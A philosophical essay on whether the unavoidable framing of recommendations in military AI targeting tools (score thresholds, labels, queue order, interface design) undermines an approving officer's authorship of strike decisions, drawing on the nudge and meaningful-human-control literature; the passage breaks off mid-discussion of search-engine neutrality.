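# The argument that neutral presentation of target recommendations is impossible

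## What a targeting tool shows and what makes a decision the officer's own

Armed forces now use software that searches intelligence for people, buildings and equipment they might attack, and presents the results to a human to approve or reject. Such a tool has to list its recommendations in some order, describe them in some words and make some easier to notice than others. One argument based on this fact is that if every way of showing a recommendation influences the person who reads it, that influence cannot stop an officer's decision to approve a strike from being the officer's own, however the software framed it. Whether this follows depends on what the officer's screen shows and on what makes a decision someone's own.

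Military writers usually call targeting tools AI-enabled decision support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support software to the 1970s. It ran at first on intricate hand-built decision trees, while newer systems learn patterns from data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by output into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe a course of action, and notes that many do more than one of these. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender, which reportedly ranks individuals by a risk score, and the American Maven Smart System. A targeting tool recommends targets and leaves approval to a person, here called the approving officer, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

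### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a barn on a farm track. A computer-vision model, which has learned its categories from labelled images, classifies the truck as military with a score of 0.74. Someone must already have set the minimum score a detection needs to be shown to the officer.

Setting the threshold for showing a truck to the officer requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score is a true probability *p* that the truck is military. Let *a* be the harm of showing the officer a civilian truck by mistake, and *b* the harm of leaving out a military one. Showing the truck has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and hiding it has an expected harm of *pb*, so the truck should appear when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is three times as bad as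 a miss, the threshold is 0.75. A truck with a score between the two appears under the first threshold, but under the second the officer never learns that the same truck was there. Real scores are also less reliable than *p*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that classifiers can report wrong classifications with high confidence.

Then the truck needs a label. The model can return only the categories its developers taught it, so if "unclear" isn't one of them, it will label an unclear truck as something else. Someone also has to choose the wording on the screen. "Truck, probably military" shows the doubt that "military truck" leaves out, and "nominated target" turns a description into a recommendation.

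Maven shows potential targets in live video inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The designers could have picked red, or a box that fades as the score falls. Such marking can start to have an effect well before the approving officer is involved, because the software also highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, as Probasco (2024) describes in *Building the Tech Coalition*.

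If there are other detections, the tool also lists the truck among them. The truck might come ninth in a list sorted by score and first in one sorted by how soon each target is likely to drive away. CSIS reports that once someone has selected a target, Maven's software can also propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for the strike.

Only a few facts fit on a label, and the officer must click to see the rest, which may include the original footage, its age, the score and any reports about who lives at the farm. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a simulation in which one design showed the probability of a target's identity on a permanent label and another showed it only when the user hovered over a dot. Users with the label understood the situation better, though the sample was small. Checks for civilian harm also depend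 on settings. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes software in which the user sets the radius around the target, the data sets to search and the number of checks. With a radius of 500 metres, a clinic 600 metres from the barn will not come up.

Developers make some of these choices years in advance, and a headquarters makes others. Probasco notes that Maven can tailor the interface to a user's role or clearance, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list letting users build their own displays among the defining functions of such systems. So the approving officer may have chosen part of what is on the screen without knowing who chose the rest.

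Ranking and labelling are much older than machine learning. American air planners have long worked from a prioritised target list, which they have recently kept mostly in spreadsheets and slides. Standard NATO map symbols mark a hostile unit with a red diamond and an unknown one with a yellow four-lobed shape.

### What the law asks the officer to judge

The main rules on whether the officer may approve a strike on the truck are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as binding on all states.

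The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An army truck will usually meet the first condition by its nature. A farmer's truck can meet it by use, if soldiers are loading it with ammunition this morning.

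Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the officer should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for "excessive". Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) discusses this standard in connection with AI-based decision support.

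The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, counts as civilian unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

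From these rules comes a first list of decision-relevant reasons, meaning facts that bear on whether the attack should go ahead:

- what the truck is, and who is using it today
- what the enemy would lose with it
- how many people are in or near the barn
- whether a smaller weapon or a later hour would spare them
- how old and how well corroborated all of this information is

The score of 0.74 is relevant only to part of the first item on the list. The truck's place in the queue and the colour of its box are not on the list, although they may be proxies for something that is. A cut-off of 0.5 may be a sensible rule for deciding what deserves a look, but an officer who concludes that a truck is military just because it appears on the screen has applied the cut-off instead of the presumption for cases of doubt.

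### Authorship

In this debate, an officer is the author of a decision when it comes from the officer's own judgment of the reasons. The closest worked-out account is by the philosopher Jannik Zeiser. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024) builds on Gary Watson and David Shoemaker to separate three questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "responsibility": who is to blame for a decision, who can explain and justify it, and whose decision it was. Authorship concerns the third, which Zeiser calls attributability.

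His example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to fill and many applications. If she reads them all herself, her choice expresses what she values in a candidate, such as diversity, team spirit or specialist skill. Now suppose she uses a tool that ranks the applicants, and she cannot tell how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, value judgments she never endorsed have shaped the result, and Zeiser concludes that the decision is less hers, even if the tool made no factual error. It is not enough for the tool's weighting to match her values by luck; she needs some insight into that weighting. The same problem can arise with the truck. A tool might have every fact about the farm right and still rank the truck first because its designers valued speed over certainty.

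Authorship of a decision is easy to confuse with causing the strike or being legally responsible for it. The programmer who set the threshold and the pilot who releases the bomb both help cause the explosion, and an officer whose missile fails to launch has still made a decision. A commander may be legally responsible for a subordinate's attack that the commander should have prevented, even though the subordinate decided to attack.

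The third is being free to say no. An officer who may reject any recommendation but approves forty in a row without reading them has that freedom and exercises no judgment. An officer who is ordered to strike and cannot refuse, but who weighs the evidence and finds the case for striking sound, has still judged the reasons. Some philosophers would insist on a real alternative here, though the definition above does not. The freedom to refuse is still worth having, and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists it as one of four properties a system needs to preserve human authority. The other three are that personnel can trace what shaped an output, that hard cases go automatically to higher review, and that no output can trigger force by itself.

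Policy debates have mostly relied on a related idea, meaningful human control. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), this idea arose from the worry that fully autonomous weapons could operate over a wide area for long periods without a human supervisor, and it requires, among other things, that operators have enough time to understand the incoming information and decide. People often describe control by the human's position, which is "in the loop" if a human must authorise each use of force and "on the loop" if a human supervises and can veto. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that adding a human at the end of the process may secure only the appearance of control, because it ignores how working with the machine will shape that person's behaviour.

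In the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons and that some human along the chain understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. Zeiser points out that this leaves open whether the relevant reasons are the decision-maker's own or those anyone ought to have. A system could therefore meet both conditions even if the officer who approved a particular strike contributed very little to the judgment.

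Authorship should not, however, require officers to verify everything themselves, since they never have. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. Zeiser accepts that people must take much of their knowledge from scientific studies or testimony, and suggests that authorship comes in degrees. He thinks machine learning may pose a special problem because developers make value judgments at many steps, often by intuition and without writing them down. Human analysts also make judgments by intuition and seldom write them down, but an officer can call the analyst and ask why the truck is at the top of the list.

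### Framing, narrow and broad

In psychology, framing in the strict sense means describing the same options in different but equivalent words, which should not change people's choices but often does. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 percent took the certain option. When other participants read the same options as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78 percent took the gamble. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the term in this sense when it lists framing, as an emphasis on gains or on losses, among the risks of military decision support. An officer faces the same kind of framing when a tool reports either "a 90 percent chance that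 no civilian is harmed" or "a 10 percent chance that one or more civilians are harmed".

For targeting tools, framing should be defined more broadly, as any feature of the display that could change while the facts about the target stay the same. This includes the threshold, the label, the yellow box, the target's place in the queue and any information the officer must click to see. In a similar spirit, Wood and colleagues warn that the way a tool presents its recommendations may predispose people to take its assessments for granted, even where humans make the entire decision. Their article surveys kinds of military AI and reports no experiment of its own, so the warning is only as well supported as the psychology research it cites.

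Someone whose choice flips between equivalent descriptions has made a mistake somewhere, but framing in the broad sense can inform as well as mislead. Suppose a change in the sorting rule moves the truck from ninth place to first. An officer who knows that the list is now sorted by how soon each target will leave has learned something from the move, and may sensibly look at the truck sooner. An officer who believes that the list is sorted by certainty will be misled. Both cases are framing in the broad sense, so calling something framing does not establish that anything is wrong. If no display is neutral, can framing ever make the decision less the officer's own?

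## The inevitability argument, step by step

A defender of targeting tools can answer no, with an argument that fits into five lines:

1. Every display puts recommendations in some order, describes them in some words and makes some of them easier to notice than others.
2. These features influence which recommendations officers approve.
3. If such influence were enough to stop a decision from being the officer's own, officers would never be the authors of decisions they reach from a display.
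4. Officers are sometimes the authors of decisions they reach from a display.
5. So framing cannot, by itself, stop a decision from being the officer's own.

Lines 1 and 2 support line 3, because if influence is everywhere and influence destroys authorship, there is no authorship anywhere. Line 5 then follows validly from lines 3 and 4, by the form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P".

Line 1 is hard to dispute, since even a display with a single recommendation has to use some words. Line 2 is a claim about behaviour, and only experiments can establish how large the effects are, but "influence" also needs defining. For example, 100 officers might each consider a strike on the truck by the barn, with 45 approving if the truck is ninth in the queue and 60 approving if it is at the top. If moving the truck to the top never turns an approval into a rejection, then 45 officers approve in both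 cases, 40 reject in both cases, and the order changes the decisions of only the remaining 15. If officers lose authorship only when the display changes their decision, the other 85 are still the authors of their decisions, and line 3 is false.

Line 3 therefore needs a looser sense of influence. It could mean that the display played some part in how the officer reached the decision. That makes line 3 true, but few people have thought that reading words off a screen is enough to make a decision someone else's, so the conclusion would matter little. It could also mean that some other reasonable display would have led the same officer to the opposite decision. This is plausible for close cases, but not for a column of tanks firing on the officer's own troops, which officers would approve in any colour and from any place in the queue. On this reading the argument applies only to close cases,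 where an officer may think hard about a decision and still have made the opposite one with a different display.

The argument depends mostly on line 4, which is supported by examples. A commander who studies a paper map for an hour, questions the scout and then orders an attack has surely made the decision, although a cartographer chose what to leave off the map. Most people will be more confident of this than of any theory of authorship that denies it, which is a good reason to accept line 4. But the commander had an hour to study the map and a scout to question. Because line 4 includes the word "sometimes", it would still be true if none of the decisions that officers reached from one particular badly designed tool were their own.

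Not everyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 accepts line 5. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that no part of the relationship between people and AI decision support is neutral, and that these systems can frame decisions and steer action without the user noticing. She is especially worried about output that matches what the officer already assumed, because then nobody catches the mistake. She concludes that safeguards have to cover a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use.

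### The cafeteria

The argument comes from a debate about public policy. In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published two articles defending libertarian paternalism, their term for steering people towards choices that are good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food changes what people take. She can arrange the food to make her customers as well off as possible, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the random or harmful arrangements, so they think she may as well do what is best for the customers.

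Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add in the longer article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, that the director could try to give customers what they would choose on their own. They argue that she often can't carry out this seemingly neutral option, because many customers have no firm preference between the fruit and the dessert before they reach the counter. If the arrangement determines what these customers take, the director cannot base the arrangement on their choices.

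The evidence is mostly about defaults, meaning what happens to people who do nothing. When companies enrolled new employees in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent. In New Jersey, drivers got a cheap insurance policy with a limited right to sue unless they asked for more, and about 20 percent bought the full right. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and 75 percent kept it. Requiring everyone to choose is not neutral either, because it produces more pension enrolment than asking people to opt in and less than enrolling them automatically. The same goes for a targeting tool that makes the officer click "approve" or "reject" before moving on.

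Thaler and Sunstein repeated the argument throughout their book *Nudge* (2008), where the director is named Carolyn and runs food services for a large school system. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, calls it arguably their most important argument. Thaler and Sunstein concluded from it that asking whether to influence people is pointless, and that planners should ask how to do it well.

The version of the argument closest to the dispute about targeting is in Sunstein's (2016) *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, which answers critics who say that nudges threaten human agency. Sunstein replies that people always exercise their agency inside some choice architecture, and that a nudge leaves agency intact because people can still go their own way. A satnav, for example, nudges drivers and makes them better able to get where they want to go. But someone can be free to reject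 a recommendation without being the author of the decision, like the officer who approves forty recommendations without reading them. Sunstein also allows that designers can aim at some kinds of neutrality, such as between religions or between men and women, so he isn't claiming that every display is biased in every respect.

The cafeteria example fits some parts of the officer's job better than others. Sunstein and Thaler rely on the idea that customers have no settled preference for the director to respect. Whether the truck belongs to an army is a question of fact, so an officer who answers it differently depending on the truck's place in the queue has been wrong at least once. Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive is more like the customer's case, because there is no formula to apply and the officer may have no view until the facts are presented in some form. The display may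 therefore help to form the proportionality judgment, but it can only help or hinder the officer in finding out what the truck is.

### Three claims about what is inevitable

The claim that influence is inevitable is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. The first is that someone always arranges the display knowing how it will affect people's choices (designed influence). The second is that someone always arranges it to produce particular choices (intended steering).

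A targeting tool could exhibit any of the three. A vendor might list recommendations by time of detection because that was the easiest order to program. The list will still influence officers, though nobody designed it to. A vendor who knows that officers approve more from the top of the list might keep the same order because officers asked for it, foreseeing the effect without aiming at it. Or the vendor might steer officers by moving suspected commanders to the top so that more strikes on them are approved.

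Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that supporters of nudging have claimed almost interchangeably that paternalism, nudging and choice architecture are inevitable. They think that only the inevitability of influence is plainly true, and that it is trivial because opponents of nudging accept it too. Paternalism is avoidable because Carolyn could arrange the food to make money. Nudging is also avoidable, because a nudge must by definition be easy to resist, and she could instead put the desserts somewhere so inconvenient that people give up on them.

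Grill gives the example of a park planner who avoids steering visitors by choosing a design only for its cost and beauty. A Zen garden may lead visitors to meditate, and an open lawn may lead them to play football. Even if the planner foresees these effects, a critic of nudging has nothing to object to as long as they give the planner no reason for or against a design.

The five-line argument relies only on the weak claim that some influence is inevitable. That makes its premises easy to defend, but the argument does not show that a vendor's steering was unavoidable. A critic can accept that some influence is inevitable and still object to influence that somebody designed.

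### The objection that design makes a difference

Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch raised that objection in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They define autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a voluntary pension plan gives employees a new option. But if the employer studies the limits of employees' decision-making and designs the plan around them, their choices reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own view of the alternatives. Hausman and Welch imagine the government flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. If it worked, they think it might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, since a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine at least knows why she did it.

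They accept that framing and inertia will often influence people's choices whether or not anyone nudges them. In those cases, they write, shaping the choice arguably makes the action "no less the agent's own", but "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They would say so even if purely rational persuasion were impossible. Someone who tries to persuade you with facts and sound arguments may succeed only because of a warm smile, but still has a different aim from someone who sets out to exploit your inattention.

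The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff made a similar objection in 2012. Grill quotes his charge that nudges are manipulative because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices". Ivanković and Moles cite his further point that a government isn't acting paternalistically if it decides it has no business improving people's welfare through the design of their choices. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the worry as one about alien control, or power over people that they cannot keep in check.

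Two complaints are mixed together here, and only one concerns authorship. Suppose a bug in one tool's sorting code puts the truck at the top of the list, while the vendor of another tool puts it there deliberately to get it approved. The officer sees the same screen and has the same thoughts in both cases. If authorship depends on whether the decision comes from the officer's own judgment of the reasons, the officer is the author in both cases or in neither. The vendor may have wronged the officer, and also the commander who trusted the tool, by trying to replace their judgment with its own. That is a serious complaint, and Hausman and Welch are right to keep it separate from the question of whose action it was.

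This also means that accidental influence threatens the officer's authorship of the decision as much as designed influence does. If deliberately ordering the targets would have taken the decision out of the officer's hands, the same ordering produced by a bug does too. A developer who says "we never intended the order to mean anything" has answered the charge of manipulation, but not the question of whether the officer made the decision.

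### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and the vendor

Ivanković and Moles reply to the objection by considering what the designer knows. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a single school cafeteria but is still an expert on behaviour. She can predict roughly what customers will choose under any arrangement, including a random one and the one already in place when she arrives. A disgruntled customer who has read about healthy-eating layouts in a magazine accuses her of manipulating him. She answers that she has to pick some arrangement, and that she will know the likely effects of whichever one she picks.

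Naïve Bill can't give this answer, because he has spent only one week at "Heuristics School" and understands the effect of only one arrangement. If he takes over a cafeteria and uses that arrangement to see whether it works, the customer can fairly complain, because Bill could have chosen an arrangement whose effects he did not know.

Carolyn and Bill differ in what they control. Both control the cafeteria, since each can move the salad. Controlling what customers do as a result also requires knowledge, which Carolyn has, so she has that control whatever she does. Later she loses her job, and the few remaining staff happen to set out the food almost as she had it. The new manager, James, knows as much as Carolyn did, sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has just as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, so it hardly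 matters whether people who can predict the results arrange the food or leave it alone. They say the same about whether someone intends an effect or merely foresees it.

The knowledge they require is modest. Carolyn needs a "fairly good idea" of the effects and a good record of predicting them. She can make occasional mistakes, and she may have this knowledge about only one setting. She predicts how groups will behave, not individuals. Casino designers, for example, know that most gamblers will go home with less money than they brought, without knowing which of them will stay at the roulette table.

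Suppose the vendor of a targeting tool runs a real version of the trial with the 100 officers and finds that moving a recommendation from ninth place to first raises approvals from 45 to 60 percent. The vendor, which had been like the cafeteria staff who laid out the food without a thought, is now in Carolyn's position. If it sorts by score, officers will approve more of the recommendations with high confidence scores. If it sorts by how soon each target will leave, they will approve more of the targets about to leave, regardless of the evidence. Even if the vendor shuffles the list, it will have chosen to do so knowing the trial's results.

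The military customer is in the same position once it has seen the results. Ivanković and Moles note that a senior official who can call on knowledgeable managers and give them orders faces the same inevitability as those managers. A programme manager who inherits the tool, reads the trial report and keeps the default order is in James's position.

A vendor that tested a single design, such as a flashing red border, and shipped it because approvals went up is in the position of Naïve Bill and is open to a charge of manipulation. Ivanković and Moles discuss the intermediate case, such as a vendor that tested three sorting rules out of ten, in a note. They treat inevitability as a threshold, so a designer who can predict the effects of some arrangements but not others is not forced into control, because it could still pick one of the others. Running more trials can improve a vendor's defence,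 but only against the complaint that it experimented on officers when it could have refrained. More trials also make it harder for the vendor to deny that it knew what the chosen order would do.

A vendor might therefore prefer to run no trials. Grill points out that once designers know such knowledge exists, not using it is also a decision. A vendor that could run the trial in a few weeks but would rather not know the result has chosen its ignorance, and it's hard to see why that should excuse it.

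Soldiers may be the readers least willing to accept that foreseeing an effect is as bad as intending it, because the rules of distinction and proportionality treat aiming at civilians differently from harming them as an expected side effect. Ivanković and Moles do not settle whether the two are equally bad in general. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm as though it were intended, and they place the burden of proof on those who think intention still matters when the effects are this predictable. Proportionality supports their view in one respect, because it covers unintended harm. A vendor that foresees the effects of its queue can likewise expect to answer for them, whatever it intended.

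They conclude that the dispute should be about content rather than form. The fact that somebody arranged the display with its effects in mind concerns form, and it counts neither for nor against an arrangement when the person arranging it knows as much as Carolyn. Content is where the arrangement leads people and for what reasons, and their argument doesn't answer any objection to that.

Grill makes the same point with a warning sign. If you choose between two signs for a power station by picking the design more likely to make people careful, you intend to influence them and do nothing wrong. Influence becomes a problem when it serves an aim that is not the influencer's to pursue. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) argues similarly that designers often have legitimate control over whether to contribute to other people's behaviour through such arrangements.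 A headquarters can properly decide that officers should look first at targets that are about to leave, and it could simply order them to. A vendor has no such authority to arrange the list to raise approval rates so that it can quote them to the next customer. Complaints like this one are about content, and the inevitability of influence doesn't answer them.

### What "by itself" can mean

Line 5 of the argument is that framing cannot by itself stop a decision from being the officer's own. The phrase "by itself" is ambiguous. Line 5 may mean that a decision doesn't stop being the officer's own merely because the display had some order, wording and emphasis. Or it may mean that no framing, however bad, is ever enough to stop the decision from being the officer's own.

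The argument supports the claim about framing as such, but not the claim about every particular framing. Line 3 begins by supposing that every framing defeats authorship, and line 4 refutes that supposition. It follows only that at least one framing does not defeat authorship. Someone defending a particular tool needs this to be true of that tool's framing, which the argument does not show.

Ordinary speech provides a parallel. A surgeon explaining an operation has to choose some words, and the choice affects what patients decide. Sunstein and Thaler report that people are far more likely to agree to a procedure when told that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead, and that doctors are subject to the same effect. We don't usually say that a patient who heard the first version has failed to consent. So far the parallel supports the inevitability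 argument.

But suppose a different operation kills one patient in ten within a month, and the surgeon says only that most patients go home within a week. That statement is true, and anything the surgeon said would have had some effect. The patient's consent is still worthless, because the surgeon left out the fact that mattered most to the decision. Nobody would accept the defence that every surgeon has to choose some words.

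A targeting tool can also mislead with one accurate word. It might mark the truck "verified" because the software has checked the coordinates against a second satellite image. An officer might take the word to mean that somebody has confirmed the truck is military, and approve the strike for that reason. If the label had been "location verified", the officer would have asked what the truck was, even though the facts about it were the same.

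A defender could reply that the false belief spoiled the decision and the framing only caused that belief, so framing "by itself" did no harm. This keeps the claim about framing true, but it doesn't excuse the tool, because the designers could have prevented the false belief by changing only the label.

A presentation can also do harm without causing false beliefs. If a tool allows forty seconds for each recommendation and puts the report about the family living at the farm four clicks away, officers may believe nothing false and still decide without seeing the strongest reason against the strike. Whether a framing is harmful depends on how it relates to the reasons for and against the strike, which the inevitability argument does not address.

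### The pessimist's inversion

The same premises can also lead in the opposite direction. A pessimist agrees that framing is unavoidable and that it influences choices, but is more confident that influence undermines authorship than that officers are ever fully the authors of what they approve. The pessimist's argument is short:

1. To the extent that framing influences a decision, the decision is less the officer's own.
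2. Every display frames, and framing influences decisions.
3. So decisions that officers reach from a display are always less than fully their own.

Logic alone can't show whether the defender or the pessimist is right, because both accept that if influence defeats authorship, no decision made from a display is fully authored. The defender holds that some of these decisions are fully authored and so concludes that influence doesn't defeat authorship, while the pessimist holds that influence does defeat authorship and so concludes that none of them are.

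In its all-or-nothing form, the pessimist's view would deny authorship to every modern commander, since anyone who uses a paper map, a staff briefing or a written report depends on someone else's selection and wording. The word "authorship" could then no longer distinguish an officer who weighs the evidence from one who clicks through it, and the view would give no reason to worry about targeting tools in particular.

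The pessimist's argument is stronger if authorship comes in degrees, as Zeiser's account allows. The pessimist then has to claim only that every display reduces the user's authorship somewhat, which is quite believable. The commander with the paper map is good evidence that people can author decisions they reach from a display, but not that the map left the commander's authorship undiminished. The example would therefore not support line 4 of the inevitability argument if that line said "fully the authors".

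Since authorship comes in degrees, a display can take away more or less of it, and the inevitability argument covers only the part of that loss that no designer could prevent. Some order is inevitable, but a flashing red border, a countdown clock and an "approve" button three times the size of the "reject" button are not. Each of these might have a small effect alone, and together they might have a large one. Hausman and Welch distinguish shaping that leaves people's deliberation no more distorted than it would have been anyway from shaping that distorts it further. For a targeting tool, the comparison would be with what the officer would otherwise have used, such as a spreadsheet, a slide or a telephone call from an analyst.

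Officers can also reduce the influence themselves, at least for a while. Ivanković and Moles discuss an objection from Gregory Mitchell, who cites evidence that asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of describing options as gains or losses. They accept the evidence but doubt that people can keep up the effort everywhere. In their example, a high-school student named Jeff reads posters in his cafeteria that warn him about food placement, and he follows their advice until exams take up his attention. Similarly, an officer who writes down reasons for the first few recommendations of a shift may no longer have the attention to do so by the thirtieth. On this point the pessimist has the stronger argument, because the influence is likely to be strongest when officers have the least attention left to resist it.

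### When someone else bears the harm

Thaler and Sunstein built their case around people who choose for themselves. They call a policy paternalistic if it aims to make the choosers better off, and the customer who takes the dessert is the one who gains the weight. Sunstein sets aside harm to third parties when he restates the aim of nudging. He and Thaler do mention "libertarian benevolence", in which defaults help vulnerable third parties, for example by letting workers promise part of their future pay rises to charity. Those third parties can only gain, whereas an officer's choice in a strike may kill other people.

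This removes the safeguard on which the defence of nudging most depends, which is that a nudge must be easy to resist. A customer who doesn't want salad can walk on to the dessert. The officer can likewise reject the recommendation, but the family in the barn, who are the people in danger, can do nothing about the order of the queue. Sunstein's point that people remain free to go their own way is true of the officer but not of the family.

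It also undermines the methods for choosing between designs. Where planners can't measure welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein propose picking the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of, because few opt-outs suggest that most people are content. In a targeting tool, opting out means rejecting a recommendation. Taken literally, the rule would favour whichever display led officers to reject the fewest targets, even if it hid every reason for doubt.

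Some evidence suggests that people tolerate nudges less when the decision is morally weighty. Sunstein discusses a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States. Most respondents in both countries approved of most of the eight nudges, but fewer than half of the Americans approved of making organ donation the default, or of adding a climate charge to air fares unless the traveller declined. Sunstein guesses that people dislike designers using inertia or inattention against them when the result may be expensive or morally troubling to them. The survey didn't cover military decisions, and people's approval would not settle what is right, but the results suggest that intuitions about nudges at a salad counter won't easily carry over to such decisions.

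The cafeteria case most like a strike is one that Ivanković and Moles take from the literature. A manager can put iron-enriched food in the most prominent place, where it will benefit most customers but seriously harm the few with haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the organs. The manager doesn't intend the harm but can predict it, and Ivanković and Moles hold the manager accountable for it, as they would if the food had already been there and the manager had left it.

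The vendor with the queue trial can make the same kind of prediction. If one in ten of the trucks the tool recommends is civilian, and first place raises approvals by the same 15 percentage points for those trucks as for the rest, then moving 1,000 recommendations from ninth place to first produces 150 extra approvals, 15 of them for strikes on civilian trucks. The vendor can't predict which officers will approve those strikes, and each officer may have thought about the decision and be able to explain it. Some recommendation always has to be first in the queue, but it doesn't have to be one of those trucks.

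## Four meanings of a neutral display, with a worked example

People usually shorten the first line of the inevitability argument to "no display is neutral". Whether that is true depends on what "neutral" means, and a vendor who uses the word about a list of targets could be promising any of four things:

- no effect: officers would make the same decisions however the tool displayed its recommendations
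- equal treatment: the display gives every recommendation the same prominence
- no steering: nobody arranged the display to bring about particular decisions
- no side-taking: the display does not favour one answer to a question of value on which reasonable officers disagree

A tool can be neutral in some of these senses but not in others. A list of targets in alphabetical order by code name may not steer anyone or favor one value over another, but it will always place a target named Anvil above one named Walrus.

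### Five targets and time for two

This example is invented and is neither a legal test nor a proposal for one. A tool recommends five targets, and the officer has time to examine only two of them closely. For each target, the tool estimates the probability that it is a military objective, its military value on a scale from 0 to 10, and the number of civilians likely to die in a strike. The last two columns of the table combine these estimates as a programmer might. The first multiplies the probability by the value, and the second subtracts half a point from that product for each expected death.

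| Target | Probability | Value | Expected civilian deaths | Probability × value | Product minus half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 9 | 6 | 7.20 | 4.20 |
| C | 0.70 | 8 | 1 | 5.60 | 5.10 |
| D | 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| E | 0.60 | 10 | 2 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The top two targets are A and D if the tool sorts by probability, E and B by value, A and C by fewest deaths, B and E by the product, and C and E by the last column. Every target reaches the top two under at least one of these rules, although the facts about the targets are the same each time.

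If one target were better than another on every measure, it would have to rank higher in any list from best to worst. For example, if the tool also recommended a target F, with a probability of 0.55, a value of 7 and three expected deaths, C and E would both have to rank above it because they are better on all three measures. But none of the original five targets is better than another on all three, so the measures alone rule out none of the 120 possible orders. A designer who wants a complete list from best to worst has to decide how much extra value makes up for a lower probability, and how much makes up for a death. A designer who sorts by a single column is still making that decision, by giving the other two columns no weight.

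A small change in the weights can change which targets rank highest. Let *w* be the number of points the formula subtracts for each expected death, so that a target's score is its probability times its value, minus *w* times the expected deaths. When *w* is below 0.32, the top two targets are B and E. Between 0.32 and about 1.58 they are C and E, and above that they are C and A. D never ranks higher than fourth. A programmer who types 0.35 instead of 0.3 therefore replaces B with C, and the officer looks closely at a strike likely to kill one civilian instead of one likely to kill six.

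All of these rules also rest on the assumption that the most promising targets deserve the closest look. If the point of looking closely is to catch mistakes, the officer should perhaps start with the targets most likely to be civilian (E and C) or those where the most civilians would die (B and D). The law doesn't determine which approach is right. It may require the officer to reject E unless a closer look removes the doubt about what E is, but the officer could still examine E first or last.

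### The argument over neutral search engines

Search engines have the same problem with web pages, and people have argued about neutral search results for about twenty years. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and the British shopping-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s, but stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. Foundem's founders started a movement for "search neutrality" and became the first plaintiffs in a case that ended with the EU fining Google €2.42 billion. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) uses their story to ask whether a neutral search engine is possible.

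Phillips-Brown defines neutrality by a system's aim. A tour guide who keeps taking tourists to shops that pay a commission is not neutral, because the guide's job is to show people local attractions and the commission is a value from outside that job. A search engine aims at relevance, so it is neutral only if nothing else affects the ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense and forest fires. Another has a few lines about Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second covers a better-known hurricane and a disaster more similar to hurricanes. Phillips-Brown argues that no weighting of these dimensions is privileged, so relevance alone can't rank either page above the other, and the ranking has to depend on some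 other value.

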